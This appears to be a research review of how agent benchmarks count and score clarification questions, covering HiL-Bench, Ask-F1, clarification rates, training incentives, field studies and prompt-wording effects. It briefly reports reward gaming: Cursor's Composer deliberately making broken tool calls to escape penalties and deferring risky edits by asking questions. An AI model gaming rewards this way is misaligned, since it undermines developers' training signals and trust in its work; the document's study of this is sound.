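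Unattended work is a stronger reason to score a question as a failure. If a company runs the sales agent overnight with nobody on call and the agent stops to ask a question, there is no report by morning, and a benchmark for that use shouldn't count the run as a success. But an agent that doesn't ask can rank the wrong region first, and the company might send out the report before anyone checks it. Many managers would rather find a question than a wrong report, although some would prefer any draft to an empty folder. An end-state grader gives both the question and the wrong report zero. Scores from unattended tests also influence which models people choose for attended work, where someone could have answered the question.

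A question shifts work to a person, and some questions shift a lot. *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts questions by the effort they demand of a simulated user. A low-effort question asks for something the user already had in mind but left out of the request. A medium-effort question is one the user thinks about but can't answer. A high-effort question requires the user to read documentation or inspect code. The paper also classes a run as high-effort if the agent responds to a vague request with a wrong solution and no question, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake. Counting the user's work is therefore a reason to penalise bad questions and silent wrong guesses, but not to give a good question the same score as either.

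The last argument against answering agents' questions is that it would spoil comparisons between agents, because simulated users leak information and deflect questions. Trinh and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing the answers in advance. Their `ask_human` tool uses a frozen language model, unchanged between tests, to match each question to a list of known gaps. It returns the stored answer, or "irrelevant question" if nothing matches. However, people have to find and write down every gap beforehand, and the tool can still deflect a sensible question. Refusing all answers doesn't put agents on an equal footing either, as GPT-5.2's memory of `edit_only` shows.

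These arguments are good reasons not to pass an agent that asks a question and stops, but they don't show that its run belongs in the same category as a wrong patch.

### Three other ways to treat a question

The simplest change is to record "asked" as a separate outcome. SWE-bench already does something similar for broken test environments. After grading, its program searches the logs for signs that, say, the container ran out of memory, and labels those failures as likely infrastructure problems. The label is advisory. The problem stays in its original category, and the total stays the same. An "asked" label could work this way if the prediction included the agent's final message. Huang and colleagues took this approach in AM-Bench, where 28 of the 48 tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their agents get no reply to a question, and they record requests separately from completion, partly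 to avoid depending on how a particular simulated user answers. (They also estimate what answers would have gained.)

Giving the "asked" outcome points is riskier. If a question earned half a point on any task, an agent able to solve only 40 of 100 tasks could score 50 by asking every time. Leaving runs that end in a question out of the total has a similar flaw, because an agent could avoid failing hard tasks by asking. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls when training its coding model, Composer. The model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail a task, because a discarded example couldn't lower its reward.

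Another option is a rubric that excuses necessary questions. Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, built such a rubric for office tasks, which they derived from O\*NET, a database of occupations and the work they involve. In one scenario, a recruiter asks the agent to contact everyone interested in "that senior opening", schedule interviews and prepare the paperwork. The request leaves out the job title, the interview time and the identifier of the hiring manager, and a simulated user holds all three. A language model then grades the run on several scales from 1 to 5, two of which concern questions:

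| Score | Autonomy | Follow-up quality |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finished alone, apart from essential inputs that only the user had | Asked clearly for everything missing and used the answers |
| 3 | Needed several meaningful interventions | Asked for some of the missing information |
| 1 | Didn't finish, or needed heavy steering and still failed | Guessed or used placeholders without asking |

An agent that asks the recruiter for the three missing facts can get full marks on both the autonomy and follow-up scales. On the follow-up scale, a vague or irrelevant question scores 2, and a silent guess scores lower. An agent that guessed and finished could still do well on autonomy, so the two scales have to appear together.

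The same benchmark has a single-turn mode, where the request is meant to be complete and no user takes part. An agent that only asks a question in this mode would score 0 for tool calls, because the rules automatically assign 0 when the agent never calls a required tool. This is reasonable if the request really is complete. Somerstep and colleagues ran about 3,200 valid scenarios with withheld information, using the model Kimi K2.5 as both agent and user. The most common result for follow-up quality was partial clarification, yet the agent often finished the workflow anyway. Finishing may be easier when the same model plays both roles than it would be with a real recruiter.

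The third option is to answer the question, as HiL-Bench does. Each of its 300 tasks has three to five information gaps, most of which become apparent only during the work. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information from the start and 39.3% when it had to ask. On the programming tasks, it fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. Models still missed most of the information they needed, but asking was now the way to pass, since guessing almost never worked.

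Applied to the earlier example of 100 tasks, the treatments compare as follows. The last row assumes that every question gets a correct answer:

| Treatment of a question | Guesser | Asker |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as a failure | 86.7 passes | 80 passes |
| Recorded separately | 86.7 passes, 13.3 wrong | 80 passes, 20 asked, none wrong |
| Answered | 86.7 passes | 100 passes |

Recording questions separately keeps the guesser ahead on passes but lets a reader see its 13 wrong results. Only answering reverses the order.

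### Does training teach models not to ask?

Developers also train models on tasks like these. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on synthetic tasks in which the agent rebuilds a feature removed from a codebase and earns reward by passing tests. If asking a question earns no reward in training, a model might learn to guess, and might keep guessing when a person is there to answer.

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high reward more likely. Sun and colleagues use a common method that samples eight attempts at a task and scores each one by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that in eight attempts at the ambiguous sales task, two ask and stop, two guess correctly and four guess wrongly. Correct reports earn 1 and everything else earns 0, so the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct guess then scores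 +1.73, and each question or wrong guess scores −0.58. The six guesses average +0.19, so training favours guessing over asking. If two attempts ask on a complete task and the other six succeed, each question scores −1.73. Training therefore discourages questions more strongly on complete tasks than on ambiguous ones.

It is harder to say whether the habit of not asking persists. A model might learn a narrow rule, such as never stopping to ask when it has no ask tool, and still ask readily when it has one. ImpossibleBench showed how much one permitted way out of a task could change GPT-5's behaviour. But a model might also learn the broader rule that asking questions isn't rewarded.

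The closest experiment is by Sun and colleagues, who trained an open model, Seed-OSS-36B, on vague requests. The model had an `ask_user` tool, and a simulated user replied. One version of the training rewarded only task success. Another also rewarded low-effort questions and respect for the user's preferences. The task score below measures how well the model located the code that needed changing, and the interaction score is the share of runs that demanded little effort from the user:

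| Training | Task score, programming | Interaction score, programming | Interaction score, web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.59 | 43.70 | 37.60 |
| Task success only | 56.77 | 42.45 | 39.60 |
| Task success, questions and preferences | 56.26 | 75.55 | 47.69 |

Training on task success alone barely changed the interaction score, which fell 1.25 points in programming and rose 2.00 in web research. This gives the hypothesis little support, but the test is imperfect. The interaction score doesn't directly measure how often a model asks questions, and silent wrong guesses lower it, so a model that asked less but solved more could keep the same score. The simulated user also answered questions, so asking could help the model earn the task reward. Training on the full reward raised the interaction score by 31.85 points in programming with almost no loss in task success, so weak questioning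 was at least easy to correct.

Composer provides more direct evidence that rewards change how often a model asks, although Composer asked more often, not less. Part of its reward depended on its edits, and bad edits lowered the reward. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. They changed the reward because the share of responses containing edits would otherwise have fallen sharply. If the earlier calculation includes a one-point penalty for a wrong edit, a guess among three readings averages 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3, so a question that scores zero is the better choice.

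*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) shows that models can also come to ask fewer questions during training, even when answers are available. Its models must identify which object a user means, which sometimes takes two or three questions. With one training method, one of the repeated runs stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 practice conversations. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the conversations that needed more. The other runs kept asking, so this may not be a general tendency.

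Trinh and colleagues blame a "misleading feedback loop" in which benchmarks reward confident guessing and developers then deploy models that guess. Their results are compatible with this explanation. Given the same ask tool on the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about 14.0% of the gaps and Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61.2%. But developers train their models in many ways, and a model may stay silent because it never noticed the gap. Trinh and colleagues improved a smaller model's questions by rewarding them, which shows that training can teach a model to ask, but not that ordinary training suppressed asking.

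The claim that autonomous benchmarks and training environments teach models not to ask is so far supported more by argument than by evidence. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks with missing information. Asking a question would end the run with zero reward for one copy and get an answer for the other. Both copies would then get new tasks and an ask tool with a person to answer, and the difference in how often they asked would measure the effect of the training.

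## What a clarification rate counts

The experiment with two copies of a model would compare how often each copy asks, so it needs a definition of asking. The usual measure is the clarification rate, the share of runs in which the agent asks at least one clarification question. But researchers differ on what counts as a question, how to find questions in the record and which runs to include, so the same behaviour can produce very different rates.

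### One set of runs, several rates

Suppose an agent attempts the sales task 100 times. It has an ask tool, and the manager also reads plain messages. In 30 runs the agent calls the tool to ask about returns. In 10 it asks only in a plain message. In 15 it states an assumption and continues, and in the other 45 it picks a file without comment.

| Rule for counting a run | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
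| The agent called the ask tool | 30 | 30% |
| The agent asked in any form | 30 + 10 | 40% |
| The agent asked or stated an assumption | 30 + 10 + 15 | 55% |

The 30% measures the use of one tool. In a harness without an ask tool it would be 0%, even if the agent asked every question in a plain message. The 40% matches the definition of the clarification rate. The 55% measures how often the manager learns that the request left something open, which may be what matters to a manager who checks reports before they go out. Calling it an ask rate would be misleading, though, because in 15 of those runs the agent didn't ask the manager anything. AM-Bench uses a wider rule that includes requests for permission, so if the agent asked permission to overwrite last week's report in 5 of the 45 silent runs, the rate under that rule would be 45%.

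Counting questions instead of runs gives additional rates. One call can hold several questions. Suppose the 30 runs with tool calls contain 40 calls and 60 questions, and each of the 10 plain messages contains one question. The agent has asked 70 questions, which is 0.7 per run over all 100 runs and 1.75 per run over the 40 in which it asked. A second agent that asks the manager seven questions in each of 10 runs, and none in the other 90, also averages 0.7 questions per run, but its clarification rate is 10%.

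An average number of questions is hard to judge without knowing how many the task needed. *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, reports the gap between how many questions a model asks before writing code and how many the task requires. Nearly all the models asked too few. Letting a model reason at length first improved its code but didn't lead it to ask more. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more questions, but many of them missed the key ambiguities.

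The fully specified version of each task provides another check, because a clarification question there is a false alarm. If the agent with the 40% rate asks in 10 of 100 runs on the complete sales task, it is responding to the missing information. If it asks in 38, its 40% rate mostly reflects a habit of asking whether or not anything is missing. This check assumes that the full version really is complete. A question about one of the flawed tasks that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified could be reasonable.

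Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, a method for training small models to ask useful questions, measured both sides of the decision on IN3, a benchmark that mixes underspecified and complete instructions. Their vague ask rate is the share of underspecified instructions on which the agent asks before answering. Their judgment accuracy covers all the instructions, and an agent is right if it asks when something is missing and goes ahead when nothing is. If v is the share of instructions that are underspecified, a the vague ask rate and f the false alarm rate, then

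accuracy = v × a + (1 − v) × (1 − f).

Suppose half the instructions are underspecified and two agents both ask on 80% of those. If one asks on 10% of the complete instructions and the other on 50%, their accuracies are 85% and 65%. Huang, Zhang and colleagues likewise found that some of the methods they compared had similar ask rates but very different accuracy. Their own method did best on both measures, with a vague ask rate of 85.6% and an accuracy of 83.95%. The same model, Qwen3-4B, had an accuracy of 65.74% without the training. The trained model must still have asked on more than 16% of the complete instructions, because its accuracy is an average of 85.6% and the share of complete instructions on which it didn't ask, so that share must be below 83.95%.

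### Finding the questions in the record

The simplest way to detect questions is to count calls to the ask tool with a script. The script gives the same total every time and costs almost nothing, but it misses questions in plain messages and questions that an MCP server raises through elicitation. It also counts approval requests that the agent sends through the tool.

The alternative is to have a language model read each run and label it. Wen and colleagues did this for three agents that search the web and write research reports. They took complete questions from three benchmarks and removed the scope (such as a time period or a population), the technical terms or the user's preferences about the answer. In a fourth version they removed everything of this kind. The labelling model, GPT-5.4 mini, read the question, the agent's reasoning and the final response, and chose one of the following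 labels:

- Ask: the agent asks the user to clarify instead of answering.
- Assume: the agent recognises the gap, states one or more assumptions and answers on that basis.
- Unaware: the agent answers with no sign that it has recognised a gap.

Wen and colleagues checked the labels against their own on about 192 responses. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.92. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance,

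κ = (p − c) / (1 − c).

The correction matters when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose 80% of responses are Unaware, 15% Assume and 5% Ask. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree 66.5% of the time, so a kappa of 0.92 would mean actual agreement of about 97%. The sample probably contained few Ask responses, so the check is stronger evidence for the other two labels.

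The results for the questions with everything removed, in per cent of responses on two of the benchmarks, were:

| Benchmark and agent | Ask | Assume | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA, DR Tulu-8B | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| ResearchQA, Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| DeepResearch Bench, DR Tulu-8B | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
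| DeepResearch Bench, Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

These agents could search, read pages and, in one case, run code, but none had an ask tool, so a script counting ask-tool calls would have reported 0% for all three. Which agent looks more careful also depends on what is counted. On DeepResearch Bench, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 12.6% of responses and DR Tulu in 1.0%. If stated assumptions count as well, DR Tulu has the higher rate, at 52.0% compared with 45.2% for GPT-5.4.

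The rate also depended on what the researchers removed. On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked in 1.7% of responses when only the scope was missing and in 9.5% when only the technical terms were. In three of the four conditions, report quality fell further in the Assume responses than in the Unaware ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice only the more serious gaps, which are also the ones where an assumption is most likely to be wrong. The combined rate of Ask and Assume responses therefore measures how often agents notice a gap, but it is a poor measure of how well they handle it.

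Labelling errors matter most for agents that seldom ask. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time, both on runs that contain a question and on runs that don't. For an agent that really asks in 2% of runs, it will report

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.8%,

more than three times the true rate. For an agent that asks in 40% of runs it will report 41%. Wen and colleagues' classifier can't have made false detections on that scale, because it found questions in only 0.2% of DR Tulu's responses on ResearchQA. But other classifiers, reading longer transcripts full of self-checks and running commentary, may do worse. A sensible procedure would use a script to find the tool calls and a model to sort them into kinds and to search the remaining text.

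### Whether the questions are good

An agent that writes "Anything else I should know?" in every run has a clarification rate of 100%. HiL-Bench, the benchmark with the `ask_human` tool, instead scores the questions themselves. Its 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries, contain 1,131 planted gaps, about 3.8 per task. Roughly 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% are ambiguities, and 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

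The tool answers only questions that match a planted gap. Trinh and colleagues recorded several phrasings of a suitable question for each gap to help the frozen model behind the tool (Llama 3.3 70B) recognise a match. A question that is too broad gets no answer. One that touches several gaps gets the answer to just one of them, so an agent that puts three requests in one call, as AskUserQuestion would allow, loses credit for two. On a human-labelled test set, the frozen model recognised 91% of the relevant questions, so about 9% would go unanswered, and 97% of the questions it accepted were relevant. Trinh and colleagues added phrasings to the weakest tasks until the recognition rate on each was above 85%.

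They compute three scores:

precision = relevant questions ÷ all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved ÷ all gaps planted

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the same idea as the share of needed questions that agents asked in AppWorld-UL. Precision adds a penalty for wasted questions, and Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays close to the lower one. Suppose a task has 5 gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, 4 of which each resolve a gap. Recall is 4/5, or 80%, and precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is then

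2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ (0.08 + 0.80) = 14.5%,

whereas the ordinary average would be 44%. The penalty can be harsh. An agent that asks one relevant question and stops has 100% precision, 20% recall and an Ask-F1 of 33.3%, more than twice the score of the agent that obtained four of the five answers.

Four models ran in the SWE-agent harness with the `ask_human` tool added:

| Tasks and model | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Tasks passed |
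|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 | 55.3% | 14.0% | 22.3% | 5.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 1.7 | 54.3% | 22.7% | 32.1% | 17.3% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 | 35.6% | 59.2% | 44.5% | 35.3% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 | 54.3% | 61.2% | 57.5% | 39.3% |
| Programming, GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.5 | 56.5% | 23.5% | 33.2% | 2.0% |
| Programming, GPT-5.4 | 1.8 | 52.3% | 27.0% | 35.6% | 1.3% |
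| Programming, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 47.5% | 36.2% | 41.1% | 5.3% |
| Programming, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.7 | 26.3% | 34.6% | 29.9% | 9.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 asked almost the same number of questions per task on database tasks (4.5) and programming tasks (4.7). Multiplying these counts by precision gives about 2.4 relevant questions per database task but only 1.2 per programming task, so counting questions alone would miss this difference. Ask-F1 also doesn't always predict success. On programming tasks, Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models but the highest pass rate, because its irrelevant questions lowered its precision without stopping it from finishing the task.

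Newer models on the same leaderboard differ in how they ask. GPT-5.5 had 55% recall on programming tasks, twice that of GPT-5.4, and passed 32% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 35% recall but passed 15%.

The measurement also depends on when an agent can ask. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks and the `ask_human` tool, but no way to inspect the database or look up business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The fall was smallest for contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself. With access, the agent found most of the other gaps only when it reached the relevant table or rule. A test that allows questions only at the start would miss most of the questions this model could ask.

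They also trained a smaller open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. Each question that hit a gap added 0.3 to the model's reward, and each irrelevant or repeated one subtracted 0.1. At the end of the run, the share of gaps it had covered was added to the reward. The agent with 50 questions and 4 hits would get 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6, an agent that asked nothing would get 0, and one that asked only the 4 good questions would get 2.0. On a task with 5 gaps, a hit adds a total of 0.5, so asking a question raises the expected reward whenever its chance of hitting a new gap is above one in six. Training raised precision, recall and the pass rate on tasks the model hadn't seen. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, though by less than training on the same kind of task. There were only 30 test tasks of each kind, and the same tool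 judged relevance in training and testing, so it isn't clear how much of the gain would carry over to questions for a person.

A relevant question is no use if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) shortened bug reports from SWE-bench Verified and had various models write questions before a separate agent began the repair. GPT-5 played the user and answered from the full bug report. They call a question answerable if the full report contains the information and the shortened one doesn't, redundant if the shortened one already contains it, and unanswerable if neither does. On 250 reports the results were:

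| Who wrote the questions | Questions per task | Answerable | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | – | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 33.9% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 36.9% | 35.6% |
| Their trained model, CLARITI | 3.0 | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| Nobody; the agent had the full report | 0 | – | 41.6% |

CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, led to three more repairs than GPT-5, effectively a tie, while asking 41% fewer questions and receiving fewer usable answers (about 1.1 per task against 1.9). It probably did as well with less information because it asked more often about the error itself, such as a stack trace or a wrong output. These questions made up 26.4% of its total, against 10.2% for GPT-5. In a separate analysis of 700 shortened reports, error information was the category most closely associated with success, although the categories' confidence intervals overlapped.

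On one report about the plotting library Matplotlib, all of GPT-5 nano's questions were redundant and all of GPT-5's were unanswerable. CLARITI asked nothing, which was the best of the three responses, but a ranking by clarification rate would have put it last.

Being answerable isn't enough either. Huang, Zhang and colleagues judge a question by how much it improves the result for the particular agent that asks it. They define its value as

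value = expected result if the agent asks − expected result if the agent continues on its own.

If the sales agent would otherwise pick one of the three files at random, asking about returns raises its chance of a correct report from 1/3 to 1, so the question is worth 2/3. The same question is worth nothing if the agent would find a note in the folder naming the right file anyway, or if it ignores the answer. Researchers estimate the value by restarting the agent several times from the same point, with the same hidden user goal, sometimes with the question and sometimes without. This works with a simulated user, but a conversation with a real manager can't be restarted, so the method is limited to training and testing.

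Scores for question quality can't be compared across benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own list of what the agent should ask. *CONTRA* (2026), a method for choosing which questions a coding agent should ask the user, reached an F1 of 19.86%, against 9.63% for Claude Code and 10.61% for OpenHands with the same model and protocol. These figures aren't comparable with Claude Opus 4.6's 57.5% on HiL-Bench's database tasks, which come from a different test with different gaps. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which tests recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on building software from incomplete client requirements, reports a clarification score alongside the share of tasks that pass every acceptance test. Its agents finish clarifying before the graded coding begins, so the score measures how well they question a client but not whether they would interrupt their own work to do so.

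### Rates in real use

Field studies can count the questions an agent asks but usually can't show how many it should have asked, because nobody has deliberately removed information from the tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared questions and interruptions in 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

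Anthropic also had Claude read a sample of 500,000 completed turns and group its reasons for stopping:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Kind of message |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% | Usually a clarification question |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Request for facts or help |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Clarification question |
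| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Request for access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Approval request |

The right-hand column applies the distinctions used for the sales task and isn't part of Anthropic's table. Vague requests accounted for only 13% of these stops. Adding choices between approaches brings the total to 48%, though some of those choices may be technical matters that Claude could have settled itself. Counting all five reasons would make the rate nearly twice as high as counting only those two.

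Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as plan mode may affect how often it asks. The sessions were also all interactive, with a person usually there to answer, so the study can't show what the same model does in a scripted run.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, gives a less flattering picture. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code and the rest from Codex, Cursor and other agents. The paper reports that agents "rarely stop to ask users for clarification", while users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back with corrections, rejections or failure reports in 45.7%. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's finding, because an agent that asked in 6% of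 turns would ask rarely but still more often than its users interrupted.

A clarification rate also depends on whether it counts turns or sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that a typical session has about four turns. If an agent asks a question in 5% of turns, and the turns are independent, it will ask at least one in 18.5% of four-turn sessions (1 − 0.95⁴). Only the per-session rate resembles a benchmark's clarification rate, which counts whole runs.

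These data contain some evidence of questions that agents failed to ask. In the autonomy study, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, some of which an agent might have obtained by asking. The later analysis estimated that users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and Claude made the rest. Some of Claude's decisions will be silent guesses about what the user wanted. But Baumann and colleagues identify a type of user who gives vague requests and leaves the decisions to the agent, and for that user a guess may be what the request called for.

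## What happens to the rate when an ask tool is added or reworded

A developer can change how often the sales agent asks without changing the model or the task. Adding an ask tool or a sentence about how busy the manager is may be enough. Researchers measure such effects by giving one model the same incomplete tasks with and without the change. Pu and colleagues did this in February 2026 at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They used LHAW, their method for turning complete tasks into incomplete ones.

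### The same tasks with and without a tool

Pu and colleagues took tasks from MCP-Atlas, which tests whether agents can find and use the right tools on MCP servers, TheAgentCompany, which consists of office work in a simulated firm, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to software projects. They kept tasks that agents could complete with full instructions, or at least get halfway through in TheAgentCompany's case, and deleted one or two pieces of information from each. In one office task, the agent has to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The shortened request still names both files and the spreadsheet to create, but omits the calculation. An agent has a fair chance of guessing it because the spreadsheet keeps a column headed "Total Earnings". The final set has 285 variants: 100 from MCP-Atlas, 85 from TheAgentCompany and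 100 from SWE-Bench Pro.

The models, all from late 2025, attempted each variant three times under each of two conditions. In one, the agent had only the shortened instructions. In the other, it also had a tool named `ask_user`, and GPT-4.1 played the user, with the complete task and a list of the deleted parts in its context. In this second condition, Pu and colleagues also added three sentences to the prompt, telling the agent that an automatic grader would look for exact answers, that the task might be missing critical information, and that it should use the tool to ask for missing details.

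Each cell below gives the share of runs in which the agent asked, then the change in pass rate from adding the tool, in percentage points. A variant passes if at least one of its three runs succeeds.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32.0 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31.0 | 48%, +7.1 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32.0 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0.0 |
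| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26.0 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21.0 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1.0 |

With the same tool and the same three sentences, the share of runs in which a model asked on SWE-Bench Pro ranged from 0% for Gemini 3 Flash to 81% for GPT-5.2. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73% of runs on MCP-Atlas but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro. One likely reason for the difference is that a code repository often contains the missing detail. Pu and colleagues classed 35 of the 100 SWE-Bench Pro variants as benign, meaning agents reliably filled the gap themselves, compared with 20 of the 100 from MCP-Atlas. But they ran each benchmark in its own harness, so the effect of the tasks can't be separated from the effect of the harness.

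Answers helped most when the missing information was critical to the outcome. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 passed every task with full instructions. When the instructions were shortened, it passed 47% of tasks without the ask tool and 78% with it. On the outcome-critical half of the shortened tasks, where the trial runs had all failed, the tool raised its pass rate from 14% to 70%.

When given an ask tool on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and its pass rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 rarely asked and stayed at 79%. It needed the answers less because it could often work out the missing detail, but it probably lost some tasks by not asking. On the 31 outcome-critical variants, Sonnet passed 45% without the tool and 48% with it, while GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71%.

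Pu and colleagues also divide the gain in pass rate by the number of questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 484 questions and Sonnet about 186, so they gained 0.07 and 0.17 points per question. The other three models gained 0.15 or 0.16. A language model that judged the questions flagged problems with their quality in 97% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked, often because GPT-5.2 had packed several questions into one call.

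This ratio is biased toward models that ask rarely. Its highest value, 0.24, is for Gemini 3 Pro on TheAgentCompany, where the model asked in 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points, or about four variants out of 85. A gain that small could be partly luck, since Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro changed by a point even though it never asked.

The published shares for MCP-Atlas look too high. Pu and colleagues define them as the share of runs with a question, but their analysis of question quality lists only 167 such runs out of 300 for Sonnet 4.5, which is 56% rather than 73%. At 1.11 questions per asking run, that makes about 185 questions, which agrees with the total of 186 in their wording experiment. Counting the same way gives 93% for GPT-5.2, 63% for Opus 4.5, 51% for Gemini 3 Pro and 44% for Gemini 3 Flash. The published shares may count a variant if any of its three runs contains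 a question. The SWE-Bench Pro shares do fit a count of runs, so Sonnet probably asked questions in 56% of runs on MCP-Atlas and 11% on SWE-Bench Pro.

Pu and colleagues don't report how often agents without the tool asked in plain messages, so we can't tell how much adding it raised the clarification rate. The sentence about missing information was true of nearly every task they used, so an agent that asked whenever it read such a sentence would seem to notice missing information.

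### Waiting, available or busy

Pu and colleagues then kept the tool and changed the description of the user. They added one of three notes to the prompt and ran Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas variants:

- Waiting: the user is in a live session, waiting to answer questions so that the result is perfect. The note ends "Do not guess."
- Available: the user is working on other things but can answer, and the agent should ask if it lacks information the task requires.
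- Busy: the user is occupied with high-stakes work. The agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure and should make reasonable assumptions about minor details.

The table shows the results over 300 runs. The checkpoint score is the average share of a task's intermediate requirements that the agent met. Without the tool, it was 39.3%.

| Note in the prompt | Questions | Questions per run | Checkpoint score |
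|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 266 | 0.89 | 64.9% |
| Available | 241 | 0.80 | 63.1% |
| None | 186 | 0.62 | 62.6% |
| Busy | 124 | 0.41 | 56.0% |

Sonnet 4.5 asked more than twice as many questions when the prompt said the user was waiting as when it said the user was busy. With the busy note, it asked fewer questions than any of the five models had under the original prompt. With the waiting note, it asked more than all of them except GPT-5.2. For comparison, Gemini 3 Flash asked about 139 questions on these tasks under the original prompt, and Opus 4.5 asked about 207. A ranking of models by how often they ask would need to include what the prompt said about the user.

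Sonnet gained less from each extra question as it asked more. With no note, it asked 62 more questions than with the busy note and scored 6.6 points higher. With the waiting note, it asked another 80 and gained 2.3 points. In Scale's summary of the study, Pu and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off in which agents ask more and get further when asking has little downside, but gain less from each question.

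The notes describe the user but also tell the agent what to do, so the experiment can't show whether Sonnet responded to the user's circumstances or followed an instruction. It probably did some of each. The number of questions also depended on what information was missing, which wouldn't happen if Sonnet only obeyed the note. Sonnet averaged 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical variants with a waiting user, and 0.22 on benign variants with a busy one.

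So in the sales task, a line such as "the manager is in meetings all day" could determine whether the agent asks about returns, even if the developer wrote it for another reason, such as to stop the agent sending progress reports.

### Styles of planning

The prompt can also affect the rate without mentioning the user. Pu and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on the 85 variants from TheAgentCompany with four ways of organising the agent's work. CodeAct, the default, has the agent act by writing code and commands. ReAct adds a written thought before each action, Reflexion has the agent assess its own work after acting, and Plan & Execute has it write a plan first.

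| Style | Runs with a question | Questions per asking run | Pass rate with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 73% | 1.8 | 40.3% |
| ReAct | 69% | 1.9 | 38.5% |
| Reflexion | 68% | 2.1 | 40.0% |
| Plan & Execute | 80% | 2.5 | 37.3% |

Planning first led to the most questions and the lowest pass rate, but the gap in pass rate is only two or three variants, which is weak evidence that planning does harm. On the benign variants, where GPT-5.2 rarely needed an answer, it asked in 88% of runs when it planned first and in 55% to 61% under the other styles. Writing a plan may bring up details that an agent would otherwise settle as it worked.

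These differences are small compared with the effect of the notes about the user. The counting problem also appears again in the CodeAct row. The row's pass rate and questions per run match the main results for GPT-5.2 on this benchmark, but its share of runs with at least one question is 73%, compared with 87% in the main results.

### Encouragement in plain messages

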